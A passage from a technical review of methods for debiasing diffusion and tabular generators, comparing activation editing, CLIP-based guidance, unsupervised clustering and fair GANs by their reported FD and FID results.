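$$s = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. For P2, the autoencoder has 4,096 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Because so few can be active, each feature tends to represent something specific, such as a moustache. The autoencoder trains on 35,000 images from the generator and needs no labels.

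The next stage finds the features that matter for an attribute value. A linear classifier like that of Parihar and colleagues gives the probability $F(s)$ of, say, "man". The attribution score of feature $i$ adds up the classifier's sensitivity to that feature on the way from a baseline $s'$ (all zeros for P2) to the actual features:

$$S_i = (s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s-s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

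The scores of all features sum to $F(s) - F(s')$, so each score is that feature's share of the change in probability. Shi and colleagues add up each feature's scores over 1,000 generated images and all steps, and select the 30 features with the highest totals.

During sampling, DiffLens multiplies the selected features by a factor $\beta$ or adds $\beta$ to them, and passes only the difference back to the network:

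$$\tilde h = h + W_{\text{dec}}(\tilde s - s)$$

Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in the image. Shi and colleagues multiply feature activations in their experiments, which leaves inactive features at zero. Multiplying amplifies signs of an attribute that are already present, so it probably has the most effect on faces that already show some of them.

DiffLens does not use feedback from the batch. The operator sets $\beta$ by hand, at 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for "old" and 5 for "Black". For attributes with more than two values, DiffLens randomly selects one value for the whole batch, so the shares can match the target only over many batches.

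### DiffLens against the alternatives

Shi and colleagues also compared the methods on P2, again with 10,000 images each and equal shares as the target. Each cell gives FD, then FID. This time they computed FID against all of CelebA-HQ, so the FID values are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Method | Gender (two groups) | Age (three groups) | Race (four groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
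| Uncorrected | 0.226, 33.4 | 0.592, 33.4 | 0.718, 33.4 |
| Latent editing | 0.003, 29.9 | 0.606, 33.7 | 0.317, 34.6 |
| Batch-level guidance on $h$ | 0.048, 31.3 | 0.511, 34.2 | 0.494, 36.2 |
| DiffLens | 0.002, 31.9 | 0.401, 31.7 | 0.447, 33.5 |

DiffLens and latent editing tied on gender, since the difference between 0.002 and 0.003 is well within sampling error. Latent editing had the better FID. On age, DiffLens was clearly best, and latent editing made the proportions slightly worse.

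Latent editing outperformed DiffLens on race, reducing FD to 0.317 compared with 0.447. If the three smaller groups were equally common, the largest group would make up 52% of images with latent editing and 64% with DiffLens, down from 87% before debiasing. None of the methods came close to equal shares of the four groups. Shi and colleagues suggest that race is hard to evaluate from appearance and that having few examples of some groups in the training data makes the features unstable.

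They also measured how similar each image stayed to its uncorrected version, using the cosine similarity of the two CLIP embeddings. DiffLens had the highest similarity for all three attributes. The margin was negligible for gender (0.948 against 0.947 for latent editing) and larger for age (0.941 against 0.909). A method that hardly changes the images would also score well, so this measure is informative only for methods that also improve the proportions.

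The comparison slightly favours DiffLens. FairFace, an outside classifier, both labelled the images used to build DiffLens's own classifier and evaluated the results, while batch-level guidance for gender used the original predictor with its CLIP labels. Setting strengths by hand also makes it easier to reach an even split on a generator one has already measured.

An ablation for gender shows that DiffLens needs both the autoencoder and the attribution score:

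| What the operator edits | How the operator selects it | FD | FID | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Largest values | 0.190 | 34.3 | 0.806 |
| Autoencoder features | Largest values | 0.303 | 32.7 | 0.939 |
| Raw activations | Attribution score | 0.072 | 41.7 | 0.860 |
| Autoencoder features | Attribution score | 0.002 | 31.9 | 0.948 |

Without the attribution score, the edit changes features that have little to do with gender, and with autoencoder features the balance became worse than the uncorrected model's 0.226. Without the autoencoder, the edit improves the balance but damages the images. The number of features matters less, since selecting 10 instead of 30 gave nearly the same balance, with an FID of 33.0.

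The features selected for gender included short hair and moustaches, but also poses. A feature for faces turned to the side scored highly for both gender and age, because in this model's output that pose often goes with older men. Amplifying all the selected features would produce more men, but perhaps also more men in profile. Shi and colleagues show that they can control pose and gender separately, so an operator could inspect the list of features and leave out those for pose. An operator using a single direction in $h$ has no such list and cannot see that pose is part of the edit.

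### Clusters without labels

All these methods require the operator to name the attribute. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025) drop this requirement in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (WACV 2026). Their method, SelfDebias, automatically finds groups in the generator's output and evens out their sizes.

Clustering the raw activations doesn't work. When Vardhana and colleagues split $h$ from 2,000 generated faces into two clusters, the clusters did not match perceived gender. Linear predictors can still succeed because gender can lie along one direction in $h$ even when other properties vary more, whereas a clustering algorithm splits the data along the largest variation.

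SelfDebias therefore trains a small network to predict, from $h$ at any step, the CLIP embedding of the finished image. (d'Audiffret and colleagues train a similar adapter for attributes that the operator describes.) The method then:

1. divides the predicted embeddings into a few main clusters, choosing the number that separates them best;
2. splits these clusters further, down to a minimum of 5% of the images;
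3. computes, during sampling, how strongly each unfinished image belongs to each cluster, and averages this over the batch;
4. moves $h$ along the gradient that reduces the KL divergence between this average and the target shares.

The last step applies the update of Parihar and colleagues with a different loss. The target gives each cluster a weight of $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of successive splits that led to it, so the clustering determines the target. Suppose the main clusters are men and women. If the men's cluster is not split, it has weight 1, and if the women's cluster is split into three subclusters, each has weight 1/2. The target share of men is then $1/(1+1.5)$, or 40%. With two subclusters of women, it would be 50%.

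On Stable Diffusion, using two clusters that happened to match gender reduced FD for gender from 0.317 to 0.009. With finer clusters, a single run reduced FD from 0.387 to 0.237 for race and from 0.488 to 0.272 for age, but FID rose from 72.4 to 87.1. Parihar and colleagues' guidance, which used labels, achieved an FD of 0.188 for race and 0.194 for age.

The finer clusters show why the results for race and age are weaker. Of the five clusters that Vardhana and colleagues illustrate, one contains mainly men, one people with darker skin and one people with Asian features, while the other two are mixed. A clustering algorithm won't necessarily find protected groups, and might instead separate faces by background or hairstyle. An operator could then even out backgrounds and leave gender as skewed as before. Vardhana and colleagues acknowledge that clusters may not match human concepts.

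For unconditional models, the only evidence is still the rise from two men to four among eight faces. A generator whose output is 30% men would produce at least four men in eight faces about one time in five without any correction. If both sets started from the same noise, the two extra men are probably due to the method, but eight faces are too few to establish a rate. Vardhana and colleagues report no FD or FID for this test.

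SelfDebias may be more useful for finding biases than for correcting them. An operator who looks through its clusters could notice an imbalance that nobody had thought to measure. Once the attribute is identified, a method that uses labels gives more control over how often it appears in the outputs.

### Beyond the bottleneck

Most of this work uses the bottleneck because Kwon and colleagues did. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) tested whether other layers would be better. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with an outside classifier, and trained a linear classifier on the activations of each attention layer at each step.

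Classifiers after self-attention layers near the middle of the network were the most accurate. Self-attention uses the same formula as cross-attention, but the keys and values come from the image instead of the text, so each patch of the image takes in information from other patches. Classifiers after cross-attention layers, where the text enters, were less accurate.

High classifier accuracy shows that an attribute can be read from a layer's activations, but not that the layer determines the attribute. Zaleska and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of changing the activations. They added a multiple of the linear classifier's weight vector in the same blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, after either the self-attention or the cross-attention layer. They also fine-tuned each kind of layer. The table gives FD.

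| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked much better when applied after self-attention for all three attributes, but for fine-tuning, self-attention was the better choice only for gender. The steering results are good evidence that self-attention is an effective place to intervene, though perhaps not that these attributes form only there.

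With the best layers for each attribute, the steering method ICM reached FDs of 0.087 for gender, 0.133 for age and 0.266 for race. On the same model, Shi and colleagues' results were better for gender (0.046) and age (0.049) but worse for race (0.401). Like DiffLens, ICM pushes a whole batch in one randomly chosen direction, so it balances the output only over many batches.

Zaleska and colleagues argue that when a prompt doesn't mention gender, the initial noise determines it. They hypothesize that self-attention then makes the parts of the face consistent with each other, so that hints of lipstick and long hair develop into a picture of a woman. An unconditional model never has a prompt that mentions gender, and its U-Net commonly contains self-attention layers too. It would therefore make sense to test all of its layers before choosing to edit the bottleneck.

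Nobody seems to have tried this on a model that takes no text. All the models that Zaleska and colleagues tested take text, and training with captions may have changed what each layer does. The procedure would be easy to repeat, since it used about 3,000 samples and 14 minutes of computation on a large processor. Rare attributes would be harder to handle. When Stable Diffusion produced too few old people, Zaleska and colleagues added prompts such as "a person with gray hair". That isn't possible with an unconditional model, and if 3% of its faces wear glasses, 3,000 samples would contain only about 90 examples.

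### Transformers

Diffusion transformers have no narrowest layer. They divide the image into patches, represent each patch by a vector called a token, and pass all the tokens through a stack of similar blocks. The supplement to *Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion* proposes, as future work, using the image tokens at some block in place of $h$, but reports no test. The method would require choosing the block and either averaging the tokens or keeping only some of them, because there are too many to process in full. Shi and colleagues also leave transformers to future work.

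Zaleska and colleagues tried steering two transformers, both text-to-image models. For SANA, which has 20 blocks, they selected the six self-attention layers with the most accurate classifiers. Judging by sample pictures, steering these six changed gender while disturbing the background less than steering all 20. For FLUX, they selected ten layers. Steering towards "woman" raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, and towards "man" raised the share of men from 39% to 95%.

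These runs pushed all the images one way, so they did not test a target distribution. But an operator might reach one by randomly steering half of the images towards each gender. If the rates stayed the same, about 51.5% of the images would show women. Like sample guidance, this would also convert faces that are far from the boundary. A batch-level loss on the same layers might avoid that, but neither this loss nor any form of activation editing on an unconditional transformer has been tested.

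## Specifying the attribute by words or example images outside the generator

Editing activations to change an attribute requires knowing which activations correspond to it, and most methods learn this from labelled images. An image-text encoder can replace the labels. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for sentences, that turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. Training on web images and their captions moves each image's embedding close to its caption's. An operator can then describe an attribute in words even though the generator takes no text.

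CLIP is the best-known encoder of this kind. SigLIP learns from the same sort of data with a different loss. It pairs every image in a batch with every caption and learns to classify each pair as matching or not (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*).

Suppose the attribute is gender, and let $t_+$ be "a photo of a woman" and $t_-$ "a photo of a man". Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a direction, and projecting an image's embedding on it gives a score:

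$$\Delta = \frac{E_{\text{txt}}(t_+) - E_{\text{txt}}(t_-)}{\lVert E_{\text{txt}}(t_+) - E_{\text{txt}}(t_-)\rVert}, \qquad S(x) = \langle E_{\text{img}}(x), \Delta\rangle$$

The score is positive if the image is closer to the first sentence. Its gradient with respect to the noisy image or the bottleneck activations is a direction in which to steer. (TES, the method of Kim and colleagues, also uses CLIP feedback but applies it to a text embedding, which an unconditional model lacks.)

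### Tagging a batch, then steering it

Tiwary and colleagues published Score Guidance in May 2026. It steers each image towards one group, and it chooses the groups so that the batch as a whole meets the target. The text version works as follows:

1. At the start of a chosen time window, it computes the clean-image estimates for the batch and their CLIP similarity to a sentence such as "a male person".
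2. It tags the most similar images as men, as many as the target requires, and the others as women.
3. At every step in the window, it changes each image's bottleneck activations $h$ to bring the image closer to the sentence $t$ for its tag:

$$h \leftarrow h - \gamma\,\nabla_h\Big(1 - \cos\big(E_{\text{txt}}(t),\,E_{\text{img}}(\hat x_0)\big)\Big)$$

For gender, the method makes five such updates per step from step 50 down to step 36. For eyeglasses, it makes seven per step from step 50 down to step 22. Updating over more steps brings the proportions closer to the target but worsens FID.

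The other version replaces the sentences with eight example photographs per group. It runs the deterministic sampler in reverse on each photograph (DDIM inversion), which gives a noisy version and a clean-image estimate at every step. The average of a group's eight estimates is its anchor $\bar e_t$. The method tags images by their distance from the anchors, then pulls any estimate farther than $r$ from its own anchor to exactly that distance:

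$$\hat x_0 \leftarrow \bar e_t + r\,\frac{\hat x_0 - \bar e_t}{\lVert \hat x_0 - \bar e_t\rVert}$$

In practice it approximates this by changing $h$.

Tiwary and colleagues prove, for a version that works directly on the estimates, that the average guided image lies within $r$ of the group's true average. A generator that always returned the group's average face would satisfy this perfectly, so the result doesn't guarantee variety. In their experiments with fewer examples, using one photograph per group made the faces near copies. The average perceptual distance between similar faces was 0.15, compared with 0.64 with eight photographs and 0.61 without guidance. With one photograph, FD for gender was 0.241, also worse than without guidance.

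### Words compared with examples

On the P2 portrait model, Tiwary and colleagues report these results for an even split. Each cell gives FD, then FID.

| Version | Gender | Race (two groups) | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.178, 54.6 | 0.334, 60.0 | 0.251, 75.2 |
| Text | 0.022, 35.2 | 0.093, 43.1 | 0.116, 55.2 |
| Example images | 0.001, 34.6 | 0.024, 39.8 | 0.012, 48.8 |

The text version generally does worse than the example version. It falls further short of uneven targets, missing 80% men by 9 percentage points and 90% Black faces by 22, compared with 7 and 18 points for the example version. The text version did better in one test that balanced gender, race and eyeglasses together, with an FD of 0.132 against 0.187.

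Tiwary and colleagues noticed that on Stable Diffusion, text guidance often changes images drastically while example images change them more subtly, and they suggest that this may explain the difference. Another possible cause is that the text version ranks images by their similarity to one sentence, which depends on more than gender. Suppose one face scores 0.30 for "a male person" and 0.29 for "a female person", and another scores 0.27 and 0.20. The second is much more clearly a man, but the method tags the first as a man sooner because its score for "a male person" is higher.

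Eyeglasses are a harder case for the text version because the second sentence, "image of a person without glasses", contains a negation. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that CLIP-type encoders give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same embedding. In one multiple-choice test, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer described what was in the picture, and 3% when it named what was missing. SigLIP was no better at negation overall. Encoders have few examples to learn from, since at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation, according to a figure cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026). If "without" mostly has no effect on CLIP's embedding, pulling a face towards that sentence could add glasses instead of removing them. This may be part of why the text version did worst on eyeglasses. Subtracting one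 sentence from the other, as in the formula for $\Delta$, avoids this problem because the shared word "glasses" largely cancels out.

The example version also depends on CLIP, because Tiwary and colleagues used CLIP to find the example photographs. For race, CLIP also labelled the training images for the classifier used for counting. A low FD for race therefore partly measures agreement with CLIP.

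For age in three groups and race in four, the example version has FDs of 0.047 and 0.010, but the paper gives no reliable figures to compare them with. Its figures for the uncorrected model and the two rival methods are identical to those it gives elsewhere for pairs of attributes, in some cases for other methods. This is probably a copying error.

The running times are also unclear. According to the paper's prose, the text version takes 7.5 times as long as unguided sampling and the example version 2.4 times as long, but the table swaps the two figures. The prose is more plausible, since only the text version has to compute gradients through CLIP.

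### An adapter for noisy images

The text version of Score Guidance shows CLIP a clean-image estimate, which is a blur early in the run. Debias Anything, which d'Audiffret and colleagues released in October 2026, never shows the encoder a blurred image. It trains a small network, the adapter $\varphi$, to predict from the bottleneck activations what the encoder would make of the finished picture. Each training step:

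1. adds a random amount of noise to a photograph $x_0$;
2. runs the frozen generator on the result $x_t$ and reads $h$;
3. adjusts the adapter so that its output points in the same direction as the embedding of the clean photograph.

The loss is one minus the cosine similarity:

$$\mathcal L = 1 - \mathbb E\,\big\langle \varphi(h(x_t), t),\; E_{\text{img}}(x_0)\big\rangle$$

Training the adapter for P2 used 28,000 portraits and took 4.2 hours on one graphics card. The adapter has 2.4 million parameters, and the same one works for every attribute because it is trained without reference to any attribute.

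One noisy image could have come from many clean photographs, so the adapter can at best predict the direction of their average embedding, $\mathbb E[E_{\text{img}}(x_0)\mid x_t]$. The encoder embeds each sharp photograph before the averaging. Since $S$ is a dot product, the average embedding gives the average score. If six of ten possible faces score +0.1 and four score −0.1, the average is 0.02, a slight lean towards "woman".

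The adapter only approximates this average. It overstates weak leanings because its output always has length one, while an average of different unit vectors is shorter. The method also uses an average score where Bayes' rule calls for the logarithm of an average probability. D'Audiffret and colleagues bound the difference by the variance of the score times $e^{2w}w^2/2$, where $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w=20$, one of their settings for gender, this factor is about $5\times10^{19}$. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing until the attribute is almost fully determined, so the method has to be judged by its results.

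This adapter can be trained on just photographs with added noise, while the similar network in Vardhana and colleagues' SelfDebias must be trained on the sampler's own runs.

### Assigning a batch of four

For an attribute with several values, the operator writes one sentence for each value and a neutral sentence, such as "a photo of a person". The direction for each value is the embedding of its sentence minus the embedding of the neutral sentence. Each image then has a score for every value, and the method must decide which value each image should take.

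Take a batch of four faces and a target of one quarter young, one half middle-aged and one quarter old. The quotas are one, two and one. Suppose the scores, multiplied by 100, are:

| Face | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Score Guidance would fill the quotas one at a time. A scores highest for "young", so it fills that quota. Among the remaining faces, C and D score highest for "middle-aged", which leaves B to become old. The total score is 9 + 6 + 5 + 2 = 22, and B, which is clearly young, would have to change drastically.

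Debias Anything looks for the assignment with the highest total. Here, B is assigned to young, A and D to middle-aged, and C to old, for a total of 8 + 8 + 5 + 5 = 26. C is already almost as close to "old" as to "middle-aged", so no face has to change much. With four faces, one could check all twelve assignments. For larger batches, the method uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure from 1955 that finds the best assignment without trying them all. The method lists each value once for every place in its quota, so "middle-aged" appears twice here. The algorithm then matches faces to places.

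When the attribute has two values, the calculation reduces to ranking the batch by $S$. For an even gender split in a batch of four, the two highest-scoring faces become women and the other two become men.

The method repeats the assignment at every guided step, whereas Score Guidance tags images once. It then changes each image's clean-image estimate by

$$\hat x_0 \leftarrow \hat x_0 + w\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_{x} S_{\pi}(x)$$

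where $\pi$ is the value assigned to that image and $\sigma$ the noise level. The gradient passes through the adapter and the first half of the U-Net, and never through the encoder.

### Lost poses and the diversity term

The score is linear in the embedding, so the formula does not weaken the push once a face clearly belongs to its assigned group. The score still pushes a woman's face assigned to "woman" towards whatever the encoder scores as most typical of women. In the batch-level guidance of Parihar and colleagues, by contrast, the push weakens as the batch approaches the target.

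This would fit a problem that d'Audiffret and colleagues illustrate with six faces from the CelebA-HQ model. Before guidance, all six were women, one looking away and one with her head turned. After guidance, three were men, and all six were centred and facing the camera.

Their remedy is a second guidance term that favours unusual images. It adds fresh noise to the clean-image estimate, runs the generator again, and compares the adapter's two predictions:

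$$f_{\text{div}}(x) = 1 - \big\langle \varphi(h(x_t)),\; \varphi(h(\hat x_0 + \sigma_s \epsilon))\big\rangle$$

Denoising pulls images towards common faces, so it hardly changes a common face but changes an unusual one more. The two predictions therefore differ more for unusual faces, which makes the diversity term larger. Steering towards larger values moves samples towards rarer faces. The idea comes from a 2024 method by Um and Ye, which measured the change in pixels, where pose and lighting have a large effect. When the diversity term was added, one of the three men in the illustration turned his head again and gained a moustache.

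The measurements are less clear than the pictures. On a smaller CelebA model, with five runs per setting, the term reduced FD for gender from 0.031 to 0.006 and raised the Vendi score, an estimate of the number of effectively distinct images, from 6.26 to 6.43. For eyeglasses, the Vendi score rose from 6.62 to 6.91, but FID worsened from 11.5 to 12.4. D'Audiffret and colleagues give no Vendi score for unguided faces under the same conditions. Unguided samples scored 5.94 in an earlier test with 1,000 faces, which doesn't suggest that fairness guidance had reduced variety by this measure. They did not measure pose, so the evidence that variety in pose collapsed is a handful of images.

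### The comparison on CelebA-HQ

D'Audiffret and colleagues ran three methods on P2 themselves, using 10,000 images per attribute and aiming for an even split. For Score Guidance, they used the version that takes example images. Balancing Act is the batch-level guidance method of Parihar and colleagues. Each cell shows FD, then FID.

| Method | Gender | Race (two groups) | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
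| Uncorrected | 0.257, 54.9 | 0.606, 62.8 | 0.666, 73.9 |
| Balancing Act | 0.043, 50.1 | 0.182, 52.0 | 0.187, 50.5 |
| Score Guidance | 0.001, 64.7 | 0.012, 65.4 | 0.075, 66.8 |
| Gentle setting of Debias Anything | 0.057, 50.7 | 0.159, 54.2 | 0.183, 45.4 |
| Gentle, diversity term added | 0.050, 48.7 | 0.147, 52.7 | 0.184, 45.2 |
| Strong setting of Debias Anything | 0.008, 50.7 | 0.008, 58.2 | 0.065, 59.8 |
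| Strong, diversity term added | 0.008, 50.0 | 0.008, 58.0 | 0.065, 59.8 |

At the strong setting, Debias Anything brings gender and race to within one percentage point of an even split and raises the share of faces with glasses from 3% to 45%. Score Guidance comes about as close to an even split, but its FID is 7 to 14 points higher. For gender and race, its FID is worse than the uncorrected model's, although balancing the output should lower FID, since the reference sets are balanced.

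At its gentle setting, Debias Anything roughly matches the proportions of Balancing Act, so their FIDs can be compared. Debias Anything is five points better for eyeglasses, 2.2 worse for race and 0.6 worse for gender, which is a good result for a method that learned from no attribute labels. For eyeglasses, moving from the gentle to the strong setting raises their share from 37% to 45% but worsens FID by 14 points. The diversity term has almost no effect at the strong setting, where one would expect the loss of variety to be greatest.

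The figures for the rival methods differ from those their developers published. The FID mismatch for gender also appears for race and eyeglasses. Tiwary and colleagues' own FIDs for the example version are 18 to 30 points lower than these, and different reference sets again seem unlikely to explain all of the gap. D'Audiffret and colleagues used the gender settings for all three attributes, which may have put Score Guidance at a disadvantage for race and eyeglasses. But the published settings for the three attributes are similar, and the gap is largest for gender, where the settings were correct. Balancing Act's FD for eyeglasses also differs, at 0.187 instead of the published 0.014. Some of this difference may come from counting each face as one value instead of averaging probabilities.

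The counts are fairly trustworthy. Those for gender and eyeglasses come from classifiers trained on the dataset's labels, with a correction for the classifiers' errors, and those for race come from the FairFace classifier. None of these classifiers is the encoder used to steer the images.

Each row comes from a single run. In the five-run tests on the smaller model, FD typically varied by 0.002 to 0.005 between runs and FID by 0.04 to 0.3. If results for P2 vary by similar amounts, the large gaps between methods are real, but a difference like 58.2 versus 58.0 in FID is too small to be meaningful.

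### Testing the adapter against the blurred estimate

D'Audiffret and colleagues tested whether the adapter is worth training by comparing it with the obvious shortcut of applying the encoder to the clean-image estimate. They used the smaller CelebA model, in which about 7% of faces wear glasses.

At the strongest setting, guidance through the adapter raised that share to 39%, and guidance through the blurred estimate raised it to 15%. The same setting may not guide both methods equally strongly, but the comparison is fair because their FIDs were almost the same, at 21.2 and 22.1. At a moderate setting, guidance through the adapter reached 27% and improved FID from 16.2 to 11.6, while guidance through the blurred estimate reached 9% and worsened FID to 19.2.

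For gender, the shortcut worked as well as the adapter or slightly better. At one setting, the shortcut reduced FD from 0.096 to 0.020, while the adapter reduced it to 0.030. The adapter therefore matters for small or rare features such as glasses, but may be unnecessary for an attribute that remains visible in a blurred image. Both results come from single runs.

In the same test, steering towards glasses at the strongest setting shifted the gender split from 57/43 to 74/26 as a side effect.

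### What the encoder learned from captions

An encoder learns what "woman" means from captioned pictures on the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) audited one large collection of such pictures, using automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of 200 million people. Men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related content. How often men and women appeared with particular terms predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also traces an encoder's biases to its training data.

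How much this matters for guidance depends on the kind of bias. Tschannen and colleagues measured how often an encoder associates pictures of random objects with "men" rather than "women". The original SigLIP did so more than 85% of the time, and a SigLIP 2 model of the same size about 57% of the time. If such a lean shifts every image's score by the same amount, it does no harm to Debias Anything for a two-valued attribute, because the method only ranks the images in a batch. (Smaller encoders tend to lean more, and Debias Anything uses one of the smaller ones.)

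Biased associations in the encoder are more worrying. If it associates "woman" with make-up and long hair, steering towards "woman" may add both, making the generated women look more alike than before. FD would not reveal this. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that biases in the embedding space carry over to image search, though it does not fully establish the cause. Search ranks images by the same kind of similarity that guidance increases, so guidance is probably affected too.

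Tiwary and colleagues ran the closest test in a generator, replacing CLIP with a debiased variant. FD hardly changed (0.022 to 0.025 for gender), while FID for gender rose from 35.2 to 50.7. They suggest that debiasing disturbed the match between text and images. They also argue that comparing images with sentences avoids biases between words, such as "firefighter" lying close to "male". That argument is reasonable for deciding whether an image shows a man, but FD measures only proportions, so the test can't show whether the generated men and women became more stereotyped.

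### Attributes that words or the generator can't capture

Some attributes are hard to describe. To balance race, Tiwary and colleagues use phrases such as "a brown person", a category with no clear boundary. People also disagree about the categories. In the audit by Girrbach and colleagues, two annotators who labelled perceived race and ethnicity had an agreement score of only 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

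Even simple words may not match the categories in the target. When d'Audiffret and colleagues balanced age on Stable Diffusion, they asked for "a young person", but the classifier sorted people into under 20, 20 to 59, and over 60. A face that the encoder matches to "young" often belongs to someone in their twenties, so the classifier puts it in the middle group.

Using example images removes the need to choose words, but averaging them assumes that a group has one typical look. If half of the examples show glasses with thin frames and half show sunglasses, the averaged anchor is a blend of the two.

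Wording seems to matter little for gender. D'Audiffret and colleagues tried five pairs of sentences, including "a photo of a lady" and "a photo of a gentleman", on the same six starting noises. Each pair changed the same two images from women to men. The researchers also steered images towards red hair and towards dark-skinned women with sunglasses, for which the datasets have no labels. The pictures look convincing, but there are only a few, and without a classifier nobody can tell what share of a large sample would match the description.

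Words also can't make a generator produce what it has not learned. On Stable Diffusion, Debias Anything brought the share of women among doctors to 51%, but nurses remained 71% women and receptionists 77%. Without guidance, the model generates almost no male nurses or receptionists. An unconditional model trained on few examples of a group would have the same limit, however well the encoder recognises that group. Stronger guidance may raise the attribute's score without producing the attribute. In one failed variant on Stable Diffusion, guidance towards eyeglasses tended to produce a bright mask on the lower half of the face.

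### What "no supervision" means

D'Audiffret and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised, by which they mean that nobody labels the generator's images or training photographs for the attribute or trains a classifier for it. The operator supplies either two sentences, or one sentence for each value of the attribute plus a neutral one. The text version of Score Guidance is unsupervised in the same sense, but the version that uses example images needs sixteen labelled photographs for an attribute with two values.

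The attribute labels come from captions that other people wrote earlier for other purposes. SigLIP 2 was trained on 10 billion images and 12 billion accompanying texts, which Tschannen and colleagues filtered to reduce imbalances and biased associations in sensitive attributes. A caption such as "woman with glasses" supplies two attribute labels. The method should therefore work for attributes that captions often mention, and less well for those they rarely mention. An encoder trained on web captions may be of little use for medical scans or sensor readings.

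D'Audiffret and colleagues also used labels to choose the guidance strength. For P2, they set it separately for each attribute, at 20 for gender, 100 for race and 500 for eyeglasses in the strong setting. They tuned the gentle setting until its FD, measured with classifiers, matched that of Balancing Act. The useful range is narrow, so an operator who has only two sentences describing the attribute would still need to label a test batch, by hand or with a classifier, to find a suitable strength.

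## Generators of data other than face images

A face image does not record the person's age or gender, so most methods for faces need a classifier or an image-text encoder to estimate them. In many other kinds of data, the attribute is part of the sample or a short program can calculate it. An operator can then count exactly how many generated samples have each value of the attribute, which removes one of the main doubts about results on faces.

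### Tabular records

A tabular generator produces rows of numbers and categories, such as a person's age, sex, occupation and income. Hospitals, lenders and statistical agencies can publish these rows in place of confidential records. If sex is a column, rejection sampling gives the target proportions without labelling errors.

Steering should be easier too. Many tabular diffusion models store a category as a list of zeros with a single one, so the entry for "woman" is 1 in women's rows and 0 in all others. The model's clean estimate of that entry is its average over all the rows that could lie behind the noisy row $x_t$, which is the probability that the row will turn out to be a woman's:

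$$\hat x_0^{(\text{woman})} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{woman}\}\,\big|\,x_t\big] = p(\text{woman}\mid x_t)$$

For faces, this probability had to come from a separate classifier. A well-trained tabular model computes it at every step, so Jeffrey guidance could use it directly. None of the tabular methods below does this, and the approach wouldn't work without changes for models that compress the row first.

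People who publish synthetic records usually care more about what a classifier will learn from them than about the share of women in them. The usual measure is the demographic-parity gap, the difference between the rates at which the classifier gives men and women the favourable prediction.

Suppose two thirds of the rows describe men, and 30% of the men and 10% of the women have a high income. Discarding half of the men's rows balances the sexes but leaves the income rates at 30% and 10%. To also remove the link between sex and income, the operator can set a target for each combination of the two. With equal numbers of men and women and the same overall income rate, women with a high income must rise from 3.3% of the rows to 11.7%, which requires an average of 3.5 draws for each row kept. Even then, occupation or working hours may differ between men and women and predict income, so a classifier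 could still favour men.

### Why a random column is not enough

A classifier trained on generated data can still favour men even if the sex column is filled with random values. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *FairGAN* on Adult, a collection of 48,842 census records that state whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a GAN on all the columns except sex and then assigned each generated row a sex at random, which left sex and income almost unrelated in the generated table. They then trained a linear classifier on this table, without the sex column. When applied to real people, it favoured men almost as much as a classifier trained on the real records. This happened because the other columns had kept their relation to income, and in real people those columns also indicate sex. A classifier could infer sex from them in the real records with an average error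 of 15%.

Xu and colleagues instead propose FairGAN, whose generator receives a sex along with the noise and produces the rest of the row. It trains against two discriminators. One is trained to distinguish generated rows from real ones, and the other to infer the sex from the rest of a generated row. To keep the second from inferring the sex, the generator has to give men and women the same distribution of occupations, incomes and all other attributes. The table gives the results for the linear classifier.

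| Training data | Income gap in the data | Classifier's gap on real people | Accuracy on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.199 | 0.178 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.180 | 0.171 | 83.6% |
| GAN with random sex column | 0.003 | 0.158 | 83.4% |
| FairGAN | 0.041 | 0.046 | 82.2% |

Compared with the ordinary GAN, FairGAN removed about three quarters of the gap and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Accuracy understates the loss, since a classifier that always predicts a low income is already right about 76% of the time. The gap varied a lot between the five tables generated with FairGAN (standard deviation 0.042), so a single table could have a much larger or smaller gap than the average.

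FairGAN keeps the original proportions of men and women but changes the characteristics of each group. This is almost the reverse of what an operator wants from a face generator, which is to change the proportions of the groups while preserving the variety within each. FairGAN's output may suit the training of a classifier, but it would mislead anyone who used the generated table to study how men's and women's incomes differ.

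### Cutting selected links

van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, point out that randomising the sensitive column makes any dataset fair with respect to itself, which is of little use if people then apply the classifier to the real population. Their GAN can remove some links and keep others. It needs a causal graph, which has an arrow from each column to the columns it influences. A separate small generator produces each column from noise and from the columns that point to it:

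$$\hat X_i = G_i\big(\text{parents of } X_i,\; Z_i\big)$$

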